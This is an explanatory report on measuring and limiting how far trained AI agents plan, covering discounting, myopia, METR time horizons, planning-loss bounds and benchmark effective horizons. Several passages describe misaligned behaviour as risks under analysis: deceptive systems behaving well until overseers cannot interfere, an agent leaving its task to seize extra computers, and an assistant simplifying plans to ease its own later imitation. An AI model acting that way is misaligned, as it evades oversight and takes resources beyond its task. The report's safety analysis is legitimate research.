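# Measuring and Limiting How Far Ahead Trained AI Agents Plan

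## What a planning horizon is and why anyone would limit it

An agent's planning horizon is how far into the future the consequences of its actions affect what it does. A thermostat has almost none, because it just compares the room's temperature with a setting and switches the heating on or off. A chess program that considers its opponent's replies has a horizon of at least a few moves, and a person paying into a pension has a horizon of decades. If a programmer wrote an agent's behaviour line by line, researchers can usually find its horizon in the code. Modern AI systems get their behaviour from training, and nobody writes their horizon down. Researchers therefore have to ask whether they can measure the horizon of a trained system, whether they can limit it, and how much ability the system loses if they do.

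### Rewards, values and discounting

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward, which is a number. The environment then moves to a new state. For a warehouse robot, the state might be its position, load and battery level, the actions are the ways it can move, and the reward might be 1 for each parcel it delivers. The agent's policy is the rule that turns each state into an action, and training adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward. An episode is the stretch of interaction over which training adds up reward before starting again from zero. For the robot, an episode could be one eight-hour shift.

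Driving to the charger earns the robot no reward, but it is often the right move because it leads to a state with higher value. A state's value is the total reward an agent can expect from that state onward if it keeps following its policy, so a robot with a full battery is in a higher-value state than one with a flat battery. Because the agent uses value to account for the future, its choices depend a good deal on how future rewards are added up.

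The usual method is to discount them. Designers pick a number from 0 to 1, the discount factor γ (gamma), and multiply a reward's weight by it once for each step of delay. Training then tries to raise the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward survives. At γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away has a weight of about 0.35, and one fifty steps away about 0.005.

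The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1−γ), and practitioners call that number the effective horizon. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step for ever has a discounted total of 10 at γ = 0.9, exactly as if it counted ten steps in full and ignored the rest. Or one can imagine that the episode has a 10% chance of ending after each step, in which case it lasts ten steps on average. (What a step is depends on the designer. A hundred steps may be two seconds of motor control or a hundred trading days, so a discount factor alone tells nobody how far ahead an agent looks in clock time.)

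The phrase "effective horizon" is easy to over-read, because nothing stops at step 10. Suppose no single reward is larger than some number R_max. Then all the rewards from step H onward are worth, at most,

γ^H R_max + γ^(H+1) R_max + … = γ^H R_max / (1−γ).

With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, all rewards from step 50 on are worth at most about 0.05 now, out of a possible 10. An agent that ignored them would rarely choose differently. But this bound depends on rewards never exceeding R_max. A reward of one million that lies 100 steps away, ten effective horizons out, is worth 1,000,000 × 0.9^100 now, or about 27, so the agent would wait for it rather than take a reward of 20 immediately.

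| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | Worth now of one million, 100 steps away | Most that all rewards from step 100 on can be worth, if none exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 27 | 0.0003 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 366,000 | 37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 905,000 | 905 |

Discounting is therefore a soft cut-off. Distant outcomes count for less, but a large enough one can still matter. Capping the size of each reward makes the cut-off firmer. At γ = 0.9 and a cap of 1, the rewards from step 44 on together add less than 0.1 to the total. With a cap of one million, this is true only from step 175. The other remedy is to stop counting rewards at a fixed step. If training stops counting at step 50, a reward at step 51 has a weight of zero, whatever its size.

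### Three distances under one name

The discussion so far is about how training counts rewards, but people who talk about an AI system's horizon often mean something else. This report uses separate names for three distances. The training horizon is the number of steps of later reward that the training objective includes when scoring an action. Look-ahead depth is the number of future steps that the agent represents or computes, and uses, when choosing an action. The goal horizon is the time between the agent's choices and the outcomes those choices serve.

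Suppose a head gardener praises or scolds an apprentice every evening for that day's work alone. The apprentice's training horizon is one day. While pruning an apple tree, the apprentice thinks two or three cuts ahead to avoid leaving the crown lopsided. That is the look-ahead depth, and it covers perhaps a minute. But the apprentice wants an orchard that bears well in ten years and chooses the cuts accordingly, so the goal horizon is ten years.

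None of these numbers determines the others. An apprentice who cuts just above an outward-facing bud out of habit, without thinking, has a look-ahead depth of zero, yet the habit still improves the tree's shape years later. Another apprentice may plan forty cuts ahead just to get a kind word this evening. In machines, a training horizon of a single step can reward deep look-ahead. For example, a program that learns to predict the next move in recorded games between strong chess players is scored on one move at a time. But the players chose those moves by working out replies several turns deep, so a program that does some of the same working-out will predict them better.

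Of the three horizons, a developer who wants to impose a limit can set only the training horizon directly. The other two are properties of the trained agent.

### Myopic training and myopic agents

Researchers call training myopic when it scores an action only by its immediate or very near reward. A myopic agent is one whose own choices ignore later consequences, however it came to be that way. The essay *Open Problems with Myopia* insists on the difference: myopic training might produce myopic cognition, but it does not guarantee it. (The essay describes its myopic agents as having a "time discount rate of zero", by which it means γ = 0. An economist would use the same words for no discounting at all.)

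Training acts on behaviour inside the window it scores. Two agents that behave identically in that window get identical scores, even if one aims only to behave well and the other behaves well now to be in a better position later. Goals that reach past the end of training could therefore survive a short training horizon.

*Open Problems with Myopia* describes a toy environment in which an agent can press a button to get +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent that presses it in ten consecutive episodes gets a total of 10 − 90 = −80 over those episodes, while an agent that never presses it gets 0. A myopic agent presses anyway because only the current episode counts for it, while an agent with a longer goal horizon refrains. In the essay, pressing is the desirable behavior because an agent that reliably takes the +1 does not give up something now in exchange for more later,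 as a deceptive system does when it acts as its trainers wish against its own aims.

The essay also describes agents that care only about the present but still don't press the button. In this version, pressing takes 10 from every agent acting after step 1,000, and the agent does not know which step it is on. If it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000, it expects to lose more than 1 right now from a general habit of pressing, so it leaves the button alone. A real system that could not tell training from deployment might reason in a similar way. This reasoning requires the agent to treat its own choice as evidence of what its predecessors did, which many agents would not do. The essay suggests building agents that cannot reason this way, but acknowledges that nobody has a precise account of what myopic cognition is.

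A simpler difficulty is that myopia constrains when an agent gets what it wants, but not what it wants. An agent could myopically pursue the goal of not pressing the button. Every sequence of actions fits some myopic goal, so knowing that an agent is myopic is never enough to show that it is safe. According to the essay, training is unlikely to produce such contrived goals in practice. That seems a reasonable guess for the button example, but it is harder to be confident about a large system whose goals nobody can list.

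### Why limit the horizon, and why developers would rather not

Safety researchers find a short horizon attractive because the behaviour they worry about most tends to benefit an agent late. An agent gains money, computing power or access as a means to something else, and must put in effort before it gets any benefit. Deceiving an overseer usually means giving up immediate advantages until the overseer can no longer interfere.

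Discounting future rewards more heavily can make a long-term plan not worth pursuing. Suppose an agent can leave its work for 50 steps, giving up a reward of 1 per step, to take control of extra computers that then bring in 10 per step forever. At γ = 0.99, the agent gives up about 39 in present value and gains about 605, so it takes the detour. At γ = 0.9, it would give up just under 10 and gain 0.5, so it stays at its work. But discounting only shrinks later rewards, so a large enough reward can still outweigh the loss. If the computers brought in 200 per step, the detour would be worthwhile even at γ = 0.9. With a fixed end at step 50, it would never be worthwhile, provided that the agent's own choices respected that end.

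A short horizon would also remove subtler harmful incentives. *Open Problems with Myopia* considers an assistant whose task is to imitate a person. If the assistant also optimized for later episodes, it could give the person an overly simple plan today, because someone carrying out a simple plan is easier to imitate tomorrow. A myopic assistant, which optimizes only for the current episode, would have no incentive to simplify the plan.

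But valuable work often takes a long time. Companies would rather give an AI agent a whole project than a single small step, and early decisions in a project matter mainly for what they make possible later. A poor choice of database on Monday may cause no problems until Thursday. A developer who shortens an agent's planning horizon risks making it take the quick option every time, and a competitor who doesn't shorten it may sell a better product.

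### METR's task time horizon

The best-known evidence that AI systems can do long tasks is the time horizon, which is easily confused with the planning horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a time horizon for each leading model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model should succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%.

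METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' durations as the human time. It runs the AI agent on each task six times, then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The figure is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

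METR published its newest measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026), citing the technology publication The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Early in the year the leading figure was far lower. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and its successor, Opus 4.6, at about twelve.

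The trend is more certain than any single estimate. Cotra notes that the 95% interval around the twelve-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks were that long. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, 31 of them took eight hours or more, and it had timed people on only five of those. The November update added much longer tasks, but most of its human times are also estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. The same reanalysis found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the spread between individual people, would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal ratios in task length also don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty. In *On the estimation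 and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that the difficulty of METR's tasks for AI systems hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

An agent with a task time horizon of a week does not necessarily plan a week ahead, even if the horizon is measured perfectly. METR warns that the number measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. An agent may also get through a long task by reacting. If a job consists of fixing two hundred faults, each with a test that passes or fails, an agent that never looks beyond the next test can finish it. METR's example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems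 that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. That requires memory, but how far back a policy remembers is different from how far ahead it plans. *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch, 2025) introduces a separate measure for memory.

A high score on METR's time-horizon measure is still weak evidence that an agent looks ahead to some extent. METR leaves out work that splits into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. In the tasks that remain, early choices presumably constrain later ones at least some of the time, and an agent that ignored all consequences would do badly. But the score is hardly evidence about the goal horizon, because an agent can work competently on a job for a week while nothing after the job's end affects its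 choices. Likewise, an agent that fails at ten-minute tasks could still be making choices that serve some distant outcome.

The November results also show where the models remain weaker. Reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that it is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Faisal reports, however, that one model, Claude Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. Late feedback therefore makes far-sighted agents harder to train, and it is also a reason to worry about them. But a bad evaluation design could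 result from either poor judgment or a short planning horizon, and the design alone does not show which.

### Looking inside: probes and causal interventions

Task scores don't settle this question, so many researchers look inside the network. One tool is the probe, a small model trained to read specific information from a network's internal activity. With the warehouse robot, researchers could record that activity at thousands of moments and train a probe to predict which shelf the robot will visit three stops later. If the probe succeeds and a similar one given only the robot's visible surroundings fails, then the network carries information about where the robot will go, though it may not use that information.

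To find out whether it does, researchers use causal interventions, in which they change the network's internal activity and see whether its output changes. They might replace the pattern that stands for one future shelf with the pattern for another and see whether this changes which way the robot turns now. If a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers, researchers can edit that reasoning instead. A clumsy change can disrupt a network in ways unrelated to plans, so careful experimenters also try random changes of the same size for comparison.

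## When a shorter horizon gives better plans: planning with a model learned from data

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that an agent planning with a model estimated from experience can do better by looking less far ahead than the horizon on which it will be judged. Most agents have only such a model, which estimates the chance that each action leads from one state to another. If an agent knows exactly how its environment works, shortening its planning horizon should make its plans worse, because it then ignores consequences that count.

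Suppose the warehouse robot gets a reward of 1 per step in its usual aisles. It could instead take a side corridor, which uses one step and gives no reward. Half the time the corridor leads to a busy bay, where the robot would get 1.2 per step from then on, and half the time to a quiet bay, where it would get 0.5. The robot has tried the corridor twice and reached the busy bay both times, which happens by luck one time in four, so in its model the corridor always leads there. At γ = 0.99, it values the aisles at 100 and the corridor at 0.99 × 120, or about 119, so it takes the corridor, whose true value is about 84. At γ = 0.8, it values the aisles at 5 and the corridor at 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, so it stays in the aisles, which are worth 100 when evaluated at γ = 0.99. But if the corridor really did always lead to the busy bay, staying would reduce the robot's discounted reward by about 19.

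### The bound on planning loss

Jiang and colleagues separate two discount factors. The evaluation discount factor, γ_eval, is part of the problem and sets how much later rewards count in the final score. The planning discount factor, γ, is a setting of the planner and can take any value up to γ_eval. The agent estimates a model, finds the policy that would be optimal at γ if the model were correct, and follows that policy in the real environment. The planning loss is the largest difference in any state between the value of the best possible policy and the value of the agent's policy, both measured at γ_eval.

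They assume that rewards lie between 0 and R_max, that the agent knows the reward function, and that it has seen n samples of what follows each action in each state. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

planning loss ≤ [(γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ))] · R_max + [2R_max / (1 − γ)²] · √( (1/(2n)) · log( 2|S||A||Π_R,γ| / δ ) )

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. |Π_R,γ| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ under some set of transition probabilities, with the rewards held fixed.

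Everything before the plus sign is the price of ignoring later rewards. It is zero when γ = γ_eval and grows as the planning horizon shrinks, and no amount of data reduces it. It equals R_max times the difference between the two effective horizons, 1/(1−γ_eval) and 1/(1−γ). For an agent judged at 0.99 that plans at 0.9, it comes to

(0.99 − 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.1) = 90, which is 100 − 10, times R_max.

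The term after the plus sign is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. It grows with γ and shrinks as n rises, halving when the amount of data quadruples. The factor 1/(1−γ) appears twice because a policy's value can be as large as R_max/(1−γ), so errors in estimating it are on that scale, and those errors add up over the steps the planner looks ahead. With little data, the sum of the two terms is smallest at a short horizon, and the best horizon lengthens as data are added.

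### Fewer policies, less overfitting

At γ = 0, the only policy that can be optimal is to take the action with the highest immediate reward (assuming no ties). The planner doesn't use its transition estimates, so errors in them do no harm. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal, and the planner relies on the estimates to choose among them.

Jiang and colleagues proved that this set of candidates never shrinks as γ rises. Their proof shows that a policy that is optimal in some environment at γ = 0.9 is also optimal at γ = 0.99 in a slowed version of that environment, where at each step the agent stays where it is with a probability of about 0.91. Every value in the slowed environment at 0.99 is ten times the value in the original at 0.9, so the ranking of policies is the same. They also proved that, unless the agent can get the top reward in every state, at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies can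 be optimal once γ is high enough. With ten states and two actions, that is 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

A planner that chooses among several hundred policies using noisy estimates of their value tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. Statisticians call this overfitting. A very flexible curve fitted to a few points follows their noise and predicts new points badly. Lowering γ reduces overfitting in much the same way as using a less flexible curve.

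The number of candidate policies affects the bound less than the paper's emphasis on it suggests. The count sits inside a logarithm and a square root, so with ten states, two actions and δ = 0.05, going from one policy to all 1,024 raises the bound's model-error term by only about 43%. Going from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 multiplies the factor 1/(1−γ)² in that term by 100, so most of the growth comes from errors that add up over a longer horizon. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) computed the bound for random problems and also found its shape fairly insensitive to how the policy count grows.

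The bound is also too loose for choosing γ, although it correctly implies that more data favours a larger value. Even with unlimited data, it guarantees only that the agent loses no more than 90 R_max, and no policy can earn more than 100 R_max at γ = 0.99. With ten states, two actions, all 1,024 policies and δ = 0.05, the agent needs about 2,700 samples of every state-action pair before the whole bound at γ = 0.9 drops below 100 R_max, the most any policy could lose. Arumugam and colleagues found that the γ minimising the bound was 0 for fewer than 50,000 samples and 0.99 for more than 900,000. In their simulations, however, intermediate values did best with only 5 to 50 short runs of experience.

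### What happened in random decision problems

To measure the effect, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random decision problems with ten states and two actions. Each action could lead to five of the ten states, with random probabilities, and average rewards lay between 0 and 1. For each problem they produced 1,000 data sets of each of four sizes (5, 10, 20 and 50 trajectories), with every trajectory ten random actions long. They then planned at eleven discount factors from 0 to 0.99 and scored each resulting policy in the true environment using a discount factor of 0.99.

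The loss was high at both low and high planning discount factors and lowest in between. The best discount factor rose with the amount of data, both on average and in almost every problem. Yet even with 50 trajectories, its average stayed below about 0.65, which gives an effective planning horizon of less than three steps, while the agent was evaluated over a horizon of a hundred.

That figure probably depends a lot on the kind of problem. If every action can send the agent at random to any of half the states, a mistake stops mattering within a few steps and looking far ahead gains little. The losses were also small, at most about 5 out of a possible 100 in the problem that the paper plots in detail. A three-step horizon would cause far larger losses in an environment with debts or doors that lock behind the agent.

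The same pattern appeared when the agent knew the rules exactly but had limited computing time. Jiang and colleagues tested this on RockSample, a simulated exploration task, using a tree search that estimates the value of each move by playing out random continuations. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 continuations per decision, the reward peaked at an intermediate search depth, and the best depth increased with the number of continuations. This experiment limited search depth directly, whereas the others changed the discount factor.

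*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) extends the trade-off to language models that operate a computer by typing commands. It analyses agents that learn by copying an expert. Training on longer stretches of the expert's work exposes the agent to more varied histories, so it has more to estimate from the same data. Under some conditions, an intermediate length minimises the error bound, and the best length depends on how much expert data there is.

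Shortening the horizon is only one way to reduce overfitting, and an imprecise one. Arumugam and colleagues kept the discount factor fixed and made the planner assume that it would sometimes act at random. Plotted against the share of random actions, the losses were almost a mirror image of the curve for the discount factor, and the best share fell as data grew. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) showed that in several learning methods, lowering the discount factor is equivalent to adding a penalty term to the training objective. *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) found that this penalty is strongest for the state-action pairs with the most data, even though those pairs need it least, and that it works poorly when data are uneven. Setting the penalty's strength separately for each pair gave better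 results. Developers who care only about accuracy therefore have better tools than a short horizon, though a short horizon chosen for safety may also improve accuracy.

### When looking further gains nothing

In any problem with finitely many states and actions, the optimal policy stops changing above some discount factor, called the Blackwell discount factor. Lefebvre and Durand (2024) use it in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* to work out when a short horizon doesn't reduce performance. Above this discount factor, a longer horizon doesn't improve the policy even with a perfect model, and with an estimated model it only adds error.

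How low the best planning γ is depends on how much actions change what comes next. If they change nothing, γ = 0 is optimal. For example, a shop that recommends products to unrelated visitors can treat each visit on its own. Jiang, Singh and Tewari used properties of this kind in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* to bound the loss from a short horizon when the model is accurate. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a problem defined by states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards.) Suppose that switching actions changes the next state at most one time in ten, and that the best and worst states differ in value by at most 1. By their formula, planning with γ = 0.9 then loses at most 8.3 in value when judged at γ = 0.99, compared with at most 90 under the 2015 bound.

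Lefebvre and Durand argue that poor observation can have a similar effect, because an agent that cannot tell states apart has less control over where it goes next. They generated 10,000 random problems with ten states and merged states until the agent could distinguish only eight, six, four, two or one. The Blackwell discount factor tended to fall as they merged more states, and it reached 0 when all states looked the same. They also trained 150 agents to balance a pole on a moving cart. The agents with the longest horizon (γ = 0.98) did best with clean sensors, but some shorter horizons did better with moderate noise. No agent learned the task with heavy noise.

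In the random problems, though, the agent saw only its latest observation. An agent with a memory could often work out which state it was in and benefit from a longer horizon again. The result may therefore not apply to language models, which work from a long record of what they have seen and done.

### The plannable range of learned world models

If long plans fail because of errors in the model, a better model should support longer plans. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested this for robots. A world model is a network that predicts how a robot's surroundings will change if it takes a given action, and a latent world model predicts a compressed description of the scene instead of its pixels.

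The researchers took moments from expert demonstrations of tasks such as opening a drawer. From each moment, the model predicted the next five steps, once for the expert's actions and once for each of 100 random alternatives. The researchers scored each sequence by how close it came to a target, the scene the expert reached some steps later. The plannable range is the largest number of steps to the target at which, on average, no more than 10% of the random sequences scored better than the expert's.

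The range was five to ten steps, depending on the visual system that fed the model, while the tasks took 16 to 53 steps. Increasing the predictor's size from 3.75 million to 305.5 million parameters improved its predictions but left the range at ten steps.

Alrasheed and colleagues then replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which makes no prediction errors. Success still fell from 92% to 41% when they moved the target from five steps away to twenty and let the planner look only five steps ahead, so prediction errors were not the main limit. The planner scored each plan by how close it got to the target within five steps, but a good plan may have to move away first, for instance to position the gripper. On a drawer-closing task, the five-step score ranked the expert's actions below most of the random sequences. When the planner looked all twenty steps ahead, the expert's actions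 scored better than every random sequence on every task tested.

The same held when the planner controlled the simulated robot through whole tasks:

| What the planner aims at | New observation after each step? | Steps imagined | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image of the finished task | No | 5 | 23% |
| Image of the finished task | No | 30 | 36% |
| Image of the finished task | Yes | 5 | 30% |
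| Image of the finished task | Yes | 30, with the same computing budget | 47% |
| Image of the finished task | Yes | 30, with six times the budget | 52% |
| Subgoals five steps ahead | Yes | 5 | 76% |

Longer look-ahead helped here although the model was imperfect, which seems to contradict the 2015 experiments. The likely reason is the timing of the rewards. In the random decision problems, every step gives a reward, so even a very short plan gets a meaningful score. In the robot tasks, only the end state counts, so the score of a plan that stops well short of it means little.

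When given subgoals five steps ahead, a planner that imagined only five steps completed most of the tasks, although a typical task takes about 33. The subgoals came from an expert's demonstration of the same episode, so the longer-range planning was done outside the planner. Engineers also divide planning this way deliberately. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) recommends splitting an agent into a high-level policy that picks subgoals and a low-level policy that reaches them, because each part is then easier to learn. This matters for anyone who hopes to make an agent safe by capping its look-ahead, because a second system can easily restore the longer-range planning.

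### When a short horizon does harm

More data cannot help if the important consequences come after the cut-off. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simple case. A greedy choice earns a total reward of H + 1 followed by a penalty of M, while a patient choice earns 0 throughout. A learner that counts only H steps of reward always makes the greedy choice, and since M can be any size, the loss has no upper limit. Tasks that give reward only on completion cause a related difficulty, because a low discount factor leaves the learner with almost no reward signal. For this reason, *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) rules out a lower discount factor as a remedy for long tasks with rare rewards.

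A short horizon can also make an agent take more risk. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that have a budget and must stop when it reaches zero. Such an agent can't lose more than it has left, so every loss that uses up its budget counts the same to it, however large, even if its owner has to cover the rest.

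In the main example, an assistant has 10 points of a user's goodwill and one answer left to give. A moderate answer gains 10 points with 90% probability and otherwise loses 20, for an average gain of 7. A very detailed answer gains 10 points with 95% probability and otherwise loses 100, for an average gain of 4.5. But the assistant has only 10 points to lose, so it calculates the averages as 8 and 9 and gives the detailed answer. If it had many answers left, it would have future rewards to protect, and with so little goodwill it would take the safer option of asking the user for more detail.

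In a second example, an agent chooses between two coins in each round. The silver coin always pays 1, and the gold coin wins or loses 10 with equal probability. An agent with a budget of 1 and three rounds to play should start with gold, because its final budget then averages 6.875, compared with 6.5 if it starts with silver. With ten rounds, starting with silver is better, because choosing silver every time gives 11, while choosing gold once and silver afterwards gives 10 on average.

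Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave this game to five language models from 2024 and 2025. The three that reason at length before answering chose gold in the three-round game and silver in the ten-round game. The other two always chose silver. The reasoning models also chose silver in the three-round game when told to answer quickly. The researchers offer this as an illustration, since it rests on a handful of prompts.

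Raising the penalty for the disastrous outcome does not help, because the agent can't lose more than its budget. Rewarding a safe alternative or lengthening the horizon can work, but with a long horizon, an agent with little left becomes more cautious than its owner would like. The theory assumes an agent that knows the odds and optimises perfectly, and the effect disappears when the budget is large. Still, a developer who shortens an agent's horizon to rule out long schemes could end up with one that gambles when its money runs low.

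### Choosing a limit

Developers can partly test which discount factor suits their own system. Jiang and colleagues split their data into three parts, planned with several discount factors using two of them, and scored the resulting policies in a model built from the third. They repeated this for each part and kept the discount factor that scored best. This method did nearly as well as the best fixed discount factor at every sample size, whereas 0.3 did badly with plenty of data and 0.99 did badly with little. But such a test can only count losses that appear in the data, which would usually leave out an owner's losses after the agent has stopped.

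Limiting the planning horizon does not make plans worse when actions have few lasting effects or when somebody else supplies nearby subgoals. It improves plans while data are scarce and rewards arrive steadily, but harms them when the outcomes that matter lie beyond the horizon or the agent can escape its losses. The improvement is temporary because the best horizon lengthens with each new batch of data, so a developer who adopted a short horizon for accuracy will have a growing reason to drop it.

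## How much look-ahead tasks require: 155 benchmark environments and language-model agents

Shortening an agent's look-ahead doesn't hurt its performance if its task never required much. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) measured how much look-ahead is needed in 155 environments that researchers use to test learning algorithms.

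BRIDGE, a collection by Laidlaw and colleagues, contains 67 versions of Atari video games, 55 levels from Procgen (a set of computer-generated games) and 33 MiniGrid puzzles, in which an agent moves around a grid of rooms. All are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. The researchers wrote a program that tried every action in every reachable state and stored the outcomes in a table, in some cases for tens of millions of states. From this table they could calculate perfect play exactly. To keep the tables manageable, they cut episodes to between 10 and 200 steps. A step in most of the Atari games lasts half a second, so 50 steps are 25 seconds of play.

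### Choosing by the value of random play

An action's value under random play is the average total reward an agent gets if it takes that action and then acts at random until the episode ends. Laidlaw and colleagues calculated this value for every action in every state, and then considered an agent that always takes the action with the highest value. This agent plays perfectly in 104 of the 155 environments, even though it chooses each action as if all its later actions would be random.

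The likely reason is that a good position helps bad players too. A football team that starts a match one goal up wins more often, even if it plays no better than usual.

Ordinary learning algorithms also do well in these environments. One popular algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), gradually shifts a policy towards actions that earned more reward. It learned to play perfectly within five million steps in 80 of the 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

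### The effective horizon, step by step

Where one step is not enough, an agent can look further before relying on random play. Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP), makes each decision as follows:

1. List every possible sequence of the next k actions. With A actions available at each step, there are A^k sequences.
2. Try each sequence m times, finishing each episode with random actions. These random endings are called rollouts.
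3. Average the total rewards for each sequence, and take the first action of the best one.

Each decision therefore uses A^k × m episodes. Since m equals A^(log_A m), this is the same as A^(k + log_A m), and the exponent combines depth and rollouts in one number. Let m_k be the smallest number of rollouts with which GORP finds perfect play at least half the time at depth k, or infinity if no number is enough. The effective horizon is then

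H = min over k of (k + log_A m_k).

An episode of T steps has T decisions, and each decision uses A^H episodes of T steps, so GORP needs T² × A^H steps of experience in total.

Suppose the warehouse robot passes four junctions and turns left or right at each. Turning right at all four delivers a parcel, which earns 1. Turning left at the first junction earns 0.2 in total, and every other route earns 0.

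| Depth k | Average reward after k right turns, then random turns | Rollouts needed, m_k | Episodes per decision | k + log₂ m_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | No number is enough | – | ∞ |
| 2 | 0.25 | 3 | 12 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 4 |

At depth 1, turning right looks worse than the guaranteed reward of 0.2, and more rollouts don't change that. Depth 2 is enough to make turning right look better, but depth 3 does so with fewer episodes, so the effective horizon is 3.

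The name "effective horizon" is unfortunate, because practitioners already use it for 1/(1−γ), which the designer chooses. Laidlaw and colleagues use it for a measure of how hard it is to find the best actions in a given task. In their Atari and Procgen experiments γ was 1, so 1/(1−γ) was infinite, but many of the effective horizons in their sense were below 5.

The effective horizon reflects the number of rollouts needed as well as the depth of look-ahead. Suppose one sequence of T actions earns a reward and all others earn nothing. One step of look-ahead is enough in principle, because only the right action has any value under random play. But random play completes the sequence so rarely that GORP needs roughly A^(T−1) rollouts to identify that action, and the effective horizon is about T. If every correct action instead earns 1 immediately, the effective horizon hardly depends on T. It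 stays just as low if all those rewards arrive at the last step, because the rollouts run to the end and include them.

### Capping look-ahead and cutting off rewards

An agent that looks one step ahead and then relies on rollouts has a short look-ahead depth, but rewards from the very end of the episode still affect its choices. Laidlaw and colleagues also calculated what happens without the rollouts. Their effective planning window is the number of steps an agent must search if it ignores every reward after them. It was longer than the effective horizon in 82% of the environments, and often much longer than the depth k:

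| Game | Steps per episode | Depth k needed with rollouts | Effective horizon, at most | Planning window needed without rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 50 | 1 | 8.1 | 44 |
| Crazy Climber | 30 | 1 | 3.9 | 18 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 15 | 1 | 8.2 | 15 |
| Kangaroo | 20 | 1 | 3.7 | 11 |
| Kangaroo | 30 | 21 | 24 | 23 |
| Breakout | 200 | 105 | 114.9 | 108 |

A cap on look-ahead depth would therefore not reduce the agent's reward in about two-thirds of the environments, provided that the agent knew the value of random play. Cutting off later rewards could reduce performance much more, though the table is about perfect play, so an agent with a shorter window may lose only a few points. But the depth cap does less for safety, because an agent that looks one step ahead using the value of random play would still seize extra computers if having them raised its later reward even under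 random play.

The depth needed can also jump. In Kangaroo, it goes from 1 to 21 when the episode grows from 10 seconds to 15. A developer who tested a depth cap only on short episodes could badly underestimate how much it would hurt performance on longer ones.

### Predicting where learning succeeds

If the effective horizon measures difficulty, it should predict how long learning takes. Laidlaw and colleagues ran PPO and another standard algorithm, DQN (deep Q-network), which learns to estimate the value of each action. Within five million steps, PPO found perfect play in 95 environments and DQN in 117.

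The formula T² × A^H ranked the environments by difficulty better than the earlier bounds. For PPO, the rank correlation between predicted and actual training time was 0.81, where 1 would mean the same order. The bound based on the planning window reached 0.69, and the other three reached between 0.24 and 0.35. For DQN, the correlations were 0.74 for the new formula and 0.58 for the planning-window bound. The correlation between PPO's and DQN's training times was 0.77, so the formula predicts each algorithm's training time about as well as the other algorithm's training time does.

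The new formula's predictions were typically wrong by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN, while the planning-window bound was typically wrong by a factor of around 100,000. One older bound had a smaller absolute error than the new formula, but it ranked the environments badly. The new formula correctly predicted whether DQN would succeed at all in 86% of cases, compared with 85% for the best older formulas.

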